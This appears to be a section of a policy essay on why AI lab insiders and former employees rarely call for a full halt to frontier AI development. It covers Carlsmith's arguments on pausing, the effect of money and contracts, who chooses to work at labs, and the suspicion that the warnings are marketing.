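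The American public may now be more willing to accept a halt than insiders assumed. In September 2026 Data for Progress polled more than 1,300 likely voters on the Sanders–Casar bill, and 68 per cent supported its temporary pause on advanced AI and permanent ban on superintelligence, Common Dreams reported. But a poll answer does not commit a voter to anything, and Congress is still unlikely to pass the bill. American opinion also does not affect whether China would cooperate, which is what worries most people who have studied the problem closely.

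### Carlsmith's case for building the brakes

Joe Carlsmith, who joined Anthropic in November 2025 to help design Claude's character, published *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* in March 2026. It makes an unusually full argument about slowing down for a piece by someone who works at a lab, though he spoke only for himself. He still works at Anthropic, so he is not an insider critic, but his reasons overlap with many of those that former employees give.

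Safety research takes time, and Carlsmith argues that humanity could die or lose control if researchers cannot make each generation of AI safe before someone builds the next. He says people who accept that safety research could fall behind in this way but reject any slowdown are in effect saying that, if it does, "our plan is to die". He wants the world to prepare now so that it can slow AI development if the evidence of danger becomes stronger.

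He also argues that two rival countries need not race to build superintelligence. Suppose the chance of extinction is 50 per cent if one country builds it first, 60 per cent if its rival does, and 10 per cent if neither rushes. A country that expects its rival to rush has good reason to rush too. But if the rival is willing to wait, rushing raises the risk from 10 to 50 per cent.

Whether waiting is worthwhile then depends on how much the country wants to dominate. If extinction has a value of 0 and a world led by that country has a value of 1, rushing is worth 0.5 × 1 = 0.5. Waiting is worth 0.9 × *s*, where *s* is the value of a world in which neither country dominates. Waiting is better if *s* is above 0.5 ÷ 0.9, or about 0.56. In that case, the race is a stag hunt rather than a prisoner's dilemma. Carlsmith admits that a government that did not believe in the danger would rush whatever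 its rival did.

Waiting also means that people keep dying of things that a safe superintelligence might cure. About 60 million people, or 0.75 per cent of the world's population, die each year. Carlsmith puts the yearly chance of an existential catastrophe from other causes, such as nuclear war or an engineered pandemic, at about 0.1 per cent. Even if superintelligence would remove both risks, he calculates that another year of delay is worthwhile if it reduces the danger from misaligned AI by somewhere between 0.1 and 1 percentage point. He thinks researchers could easily achieve such reductions for several years, but perhaps not for decades.

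For the same reason, he objects to keeping a pause in place until there is a formal proof of safety or an extremely thorough consensus. This objection may apply to the *Statement on Superintelligence*, depending on how strict a standard "broad scientific consensus" is meant to be.

His main doubt about a long halt is that algorithms would keep improving. He cites an estimate that the computing power needed for a given level of performance halves about every eight months. If the leading lab stopped, a secret project with a tenth of its computing power would need 3.3 halvings to catch up, or about 27 months. A project with a hundredth would need almost four and a half years. By the same arithmetic, the hidden project in *Plan A*, with a thirtieth of the leading labs' computing power, would match their old models in a little over three years.

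*Plan A* allows that project more than a decade to reach a harder goal, an intelligence explosion. The comparison still shows how much depends on whether a chip shortage would slow secret research. Carlsmith expects progress to slow during a pause, but says AI could also speed it up. Inspectors can find a large data centre much more easily than a small team working on algorithms. Carlsmith thinks the surveillance needed to find every such team would itself be frightening.

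A pause between rivals also needs a way to end. Within one country, a regulator can study a lab's secret methods and decide whether its next model is safe. An international regulator would need staff whom both the United States and China trusted with their secrets. The two governments could publish everything, as *Plan A* proposes, but the country in the lead would lose much of its advantage. They could also pause without a procedure for restarting, which Carlsmith considers a serious flaw.

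He worries most that enforcing a worldwide slowdown could concentrate control of AI in one project or one dominant country. He also thinks some safety advocates have been too reluctant to admit that slowing down could help authoritarian governments catch up.

Still, he thinks a large group of countries could probably prevent anyone from building world-ending AI for at least a few years, and that those years would be the most valuable for alignment research. Within each country, he would make it illegal to take a dangerous next step until a neutral third party had certified that it was safe. His plan combines oversight with a coordinated pause when needed. He rejects the idea that safety researchers should abandon technical work and campaign only for a ban.

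Most of his objections apply to a halt that lasts for decades. Apart from the difficulty of getting rivals to join and the risk of a political backlash, they are much weaker against a three-year halt starting immediately. His essay therefore explains why a thoughtful insider would reject an indefinite halt, but gives less reason to reject a short one.

### Influence and the charge of tactical silence

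The wish to protect their influence inside a lab does not seem to fully explain why critics stop short of calling for a halt, because they should then become bolder once they leave. The six who left OpenAI in 2024 did not ask for a pause, and some of the bluntest statements since then have come from people who stayed. For example, Elizabeth Edwards-Appell, an operations manager at Anthropic, called the industry's attempt to build things smarter than humans "an insane and suicidal thing to do" in a signed comment on *Pacing the Frontier*.

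Former employees can still have reasons to be tactful. Vice-President JD Vance read *AI 2027*, according to 80,000 Hours, so Kokotajlo may now have more political influence to protect than he had at OpenAI. Many current staff are also cautious. Almost a quarter of the first signatories of *Pacing the Frontier* withheld their names. They may privately want a halt, but their anonymity is weak evidence of that, because the statement they signed asked for much less.

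Connor Leahy and Gabriel Alfour, two campaigners who want AGI development to stop, made a harsher accusation in late 2023. They said they had met too many people in AI safety who thought a stop would be good but impossible, and so supported weaker policies and avoided saying what they wanted. Leahy and Alfour called this lying, because it predictably misled the public. They said the practice also made it harder for everyone else to be honest, and that as a result people had repeatedly told them that theirs was a minority view.

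Their main example was the responsible scaling policy, under which a company promises stronger safeguards as its models become more capable. They thought that many supporters of these policies privately believed all AGI progress should stop, and that labs used the policies to make a moratorium seem extreme.

One critic replied that people can honestly campaign for their second choice. Someone who wants a $20 minimum wage may campaign for $15 because it is more likely to pass, and this is dishonest only if they conceal their preference for $20. Another doubted that most safety staff at the labs secretly wanted a stop, and feared that such accusations would make sincere disagreement look dishonest. A third, who worked in animal advocacy, said that social movements need people who compromise as well as people who make radical demands.

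At a Senate hearing on 16 May 2023, Richard Blumenthal asked Sam Altman about his earlier statement that superhuman AI was probably the greatest threat to humanity's existence, and Altman talked about jobs. When Gary Marcus, another witness, said that Altman had not named his worst fear, Altman answered that the industry might "cause significant harm to the world". This was a striking understatement, but two weeks later he signed the public statement on extinction. As far as anyone knows, he was not hiding a wish for a halt.

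Some people with strong ties to the labs have made the kind of statement Leahy and Alfour wanted. Holden Karnofsky, who is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, said in *Joining the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace* (2024) that the world would pause AI development "if it were all up to me". Carlsmith wrote in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (2025) that in a wiser and better-coordinated world, no company would be allowed to develop superintelligence given what people now know. He put the chance that this technology destroys humanity's future in double digits. He still did not think Anthropic should shut down alone, because some rivals would carry on.

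These examples show that someone can openly wish for a stop and still support weaker measures, but not how many others keep such a wish quiet. In *Plan 1 and Plan 2*, an online debate from October 2025, participants discussed why people who would welcome an international stop might not say so. One suspected that wanting to feel important and in control mattered more than wanting wealth. But he or she had also explained the argument that alignment is hard to several people, step by step, and found that some understood it and sincerely disagreed.

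A pledge to walk out only if enough others sign might reveal how many employees want to stop but fear acting alone, since they could sign it while those who sincerely oppose stopping would refuse. *Could Frontier AI Researchers Collectively Slow the Race?* suggests counting employees at seven labs, including the Chinese companies Alibaba and DeepSeek, towards the number needed to trigger a joint walkout.

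Alfour (2026), in *The Spectre haunting the "AI Safety" Community*, extended the accusation to think tanks, funders and organisations that test AI. He argued that they avoid telling politicians about the risk of extinction because they want to seem respectable and have ties to AI companies. Experts had warned his campaign group, ControlAI, that politicians would not listen, but it briefed more than 150 British lawmakers in a little over a year, and 112 supported its campaign for binding regulation.

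A critic in the discussion of *The Spectre haunting the "AI Safety" Community* counted only 35 members of the House of Commons, which has 650, among the 112 signatories. The critic looked up five of them and found that only one had spoken about superintelligence. Alfour replied that he was disputing the experts' claim that politicians would not listen to the message, not trying to prove that his campaign had succeeded. He is right that the experts were too timid about what politicians would listen to. But signatures fall far short of legislation, so insiders could still be right that a halt is politically unrealistic.

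### Money and contracts

Money does not seem to explain why most critics stop short of a full halt, since those who risked their wealth or had no vested equity also tended to make limited or conditional demands. Kokotajlo risked most of his family's wealth and began by asking for disclosure. Coxon left Anthropic before any of his equity had vested, and suggested a ban only as a possible last resort. The hunger strikers had no equity, and most did not ask any lab to stop on its own.

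Non-disparagement contracts also fail to explain why most insider critics don't call for a full halt. OpenAI dropped its non-disparagement clause in May 2024, but the former employees who signed the Right to Warn letter the following month asked only for disclosure. More than a year passed before prominent former employees called for a pause or a ban. Carlsmith wrote that Anthropic had also used secret non-disparagement agreements, but had discontinued them and no longer enforced the old ones.

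Money may do more to explain who stays and what they notice. Axios observed that other researchers who resigned over safety had first worked for years, presumably until their stock vested. A reader of *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* asked why Carlsmith would accept equity when his work might lead him to conclude that training or releasing Claude was unsafe. Saying so could then cost him a great deal of money.

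Carlsmith acknowledged the risk and planned to keep his spending low enough to be comfortable if he left or the equity lost its value. He also arranged to write about AI without Anthropic's approval, except about his own work there, but he still expected social pressure and confidential information to make public writing harder. It might be harder still for an employee with smaller savings or a weaker bargaining position.

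### Who goes to work at a lab

People who think frontier AI development is simply wrong are unlikely to take a job doing it, so they seldom become former employees. If this explains why so few former employees call for a halt, lab staff should be less likely than the public to support one, and those who leave should want much the same things as those who stay.

In February 2026, 63 per cent of American adults said AI was advancing too quickly and 2 per cent said too slowly, according to Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026). Thinking that AI is moving too fast is a much weaker view than wanting it to stop. The surveys discussed here also include no comparable poll of lab staff.

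In interviews, AI researchers' views more closely match those of the employees who left. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) reports interviews with 25 leading researchers from frontier labs and universities in August and September 2025. Twenty considered the automation of AI research one of the most severe and urgent risks. Almost all interviewees favoured more transparency, but they were split over whether regulators should set "red lines" that developers must not cross.

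The people who left OpenAI in 2024 mostly asked for the kind of measure these researchers agreed on. Their requests may simply have reflected professional opinion. However, the interviews took place a year later, and 25 researchers are too few to represent a whole field.

The labs also attract people who take the danger seriously. In the interviews, academics were more sceptical than lab researchers that AI progress would become explosive. In the 2025 survey of experts, AI safety researchers gave an average of 1.57 on the same five-point scale to the claim that people generally overstate catastrophic risks, while academics and engineers both averaged above 3. Many of the insider critics came from safety teams, so it is unlikely that they moderated their demands because they thought the danger was small.

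Joining a lab seems to require believing that it is better to be inside than to stay away. Carlsmith thought Anthropic probably did more good than harm, though he was less sure than he wanted to be. One reader thought his essay completely justified not working there, could not understand why he joined, and would have preferred him to work for an international treaty. Someone who reasoned that way would never have joined Anthropic, so they could not later resign in protest.

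This explanation fits the cases well, but the evidence leaves out people who turned down lab jobs. It also cannot explain why former employees demanded more in 2026 than in 2024. The events of those two years probably contributed more to that change.

### Whether the warnings are marketing

Many sceptics suspect that insiders exaggerate AI's power in order to attract investors or win favourable rules. This suspicion dates back at least to the statements of 2023. *Measuring the Machine* (2026) recounts that critics accused prominent signatories of trying to "moat out" their competitors, or shut them out of the market. The AI ethics researcher Joanna Bryson called the one-sentence statement on extinction "openly regulatory interference".

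A company using fear as advertising would want its product to sound immensely powerful, but it would not want anyone to stop selling it. It might therefore warn of extinction without demanding a halt, as the chief executives did in the statement they signed in 2023. Sceptics also have reason to look closely at what *Pacing the Frontier* left out, because OpenAI helped with its wording.

The suspicion is much less convincing about people like Coxon, who gave up his Anthropic equity, or Saunders, whose account of OpenAI's weak security reflected badly on the company. *Pacing the Frontier* also had signatories from companies with many bitter rivalries, as Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project, an AI watchdog group, told Fortune (2026). Their agreement is hard to explain as one company's campaign, though rivals can still share an interest in making their industry look important.

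In the debate over Leahy and Alfour's accusation, one reader argued that people expect someone who fears extinction to oppose the work that might cause it. So when a chief executive gives alarming odds and then raises billions to build the technology, some conclude that he is hiding how worried he is, and others that he was never worried.

People can also believe their own exaggerations. Anthropic's employees reported a much larger speed-up from AI than METR measured in a separate study. METR thought its figure was too low, but the gap is still a reason to check insiders' impressions against measurements. Coxon's lost equity is good evidence that he believed what he said about extinction, but it doesn't show that he was right.
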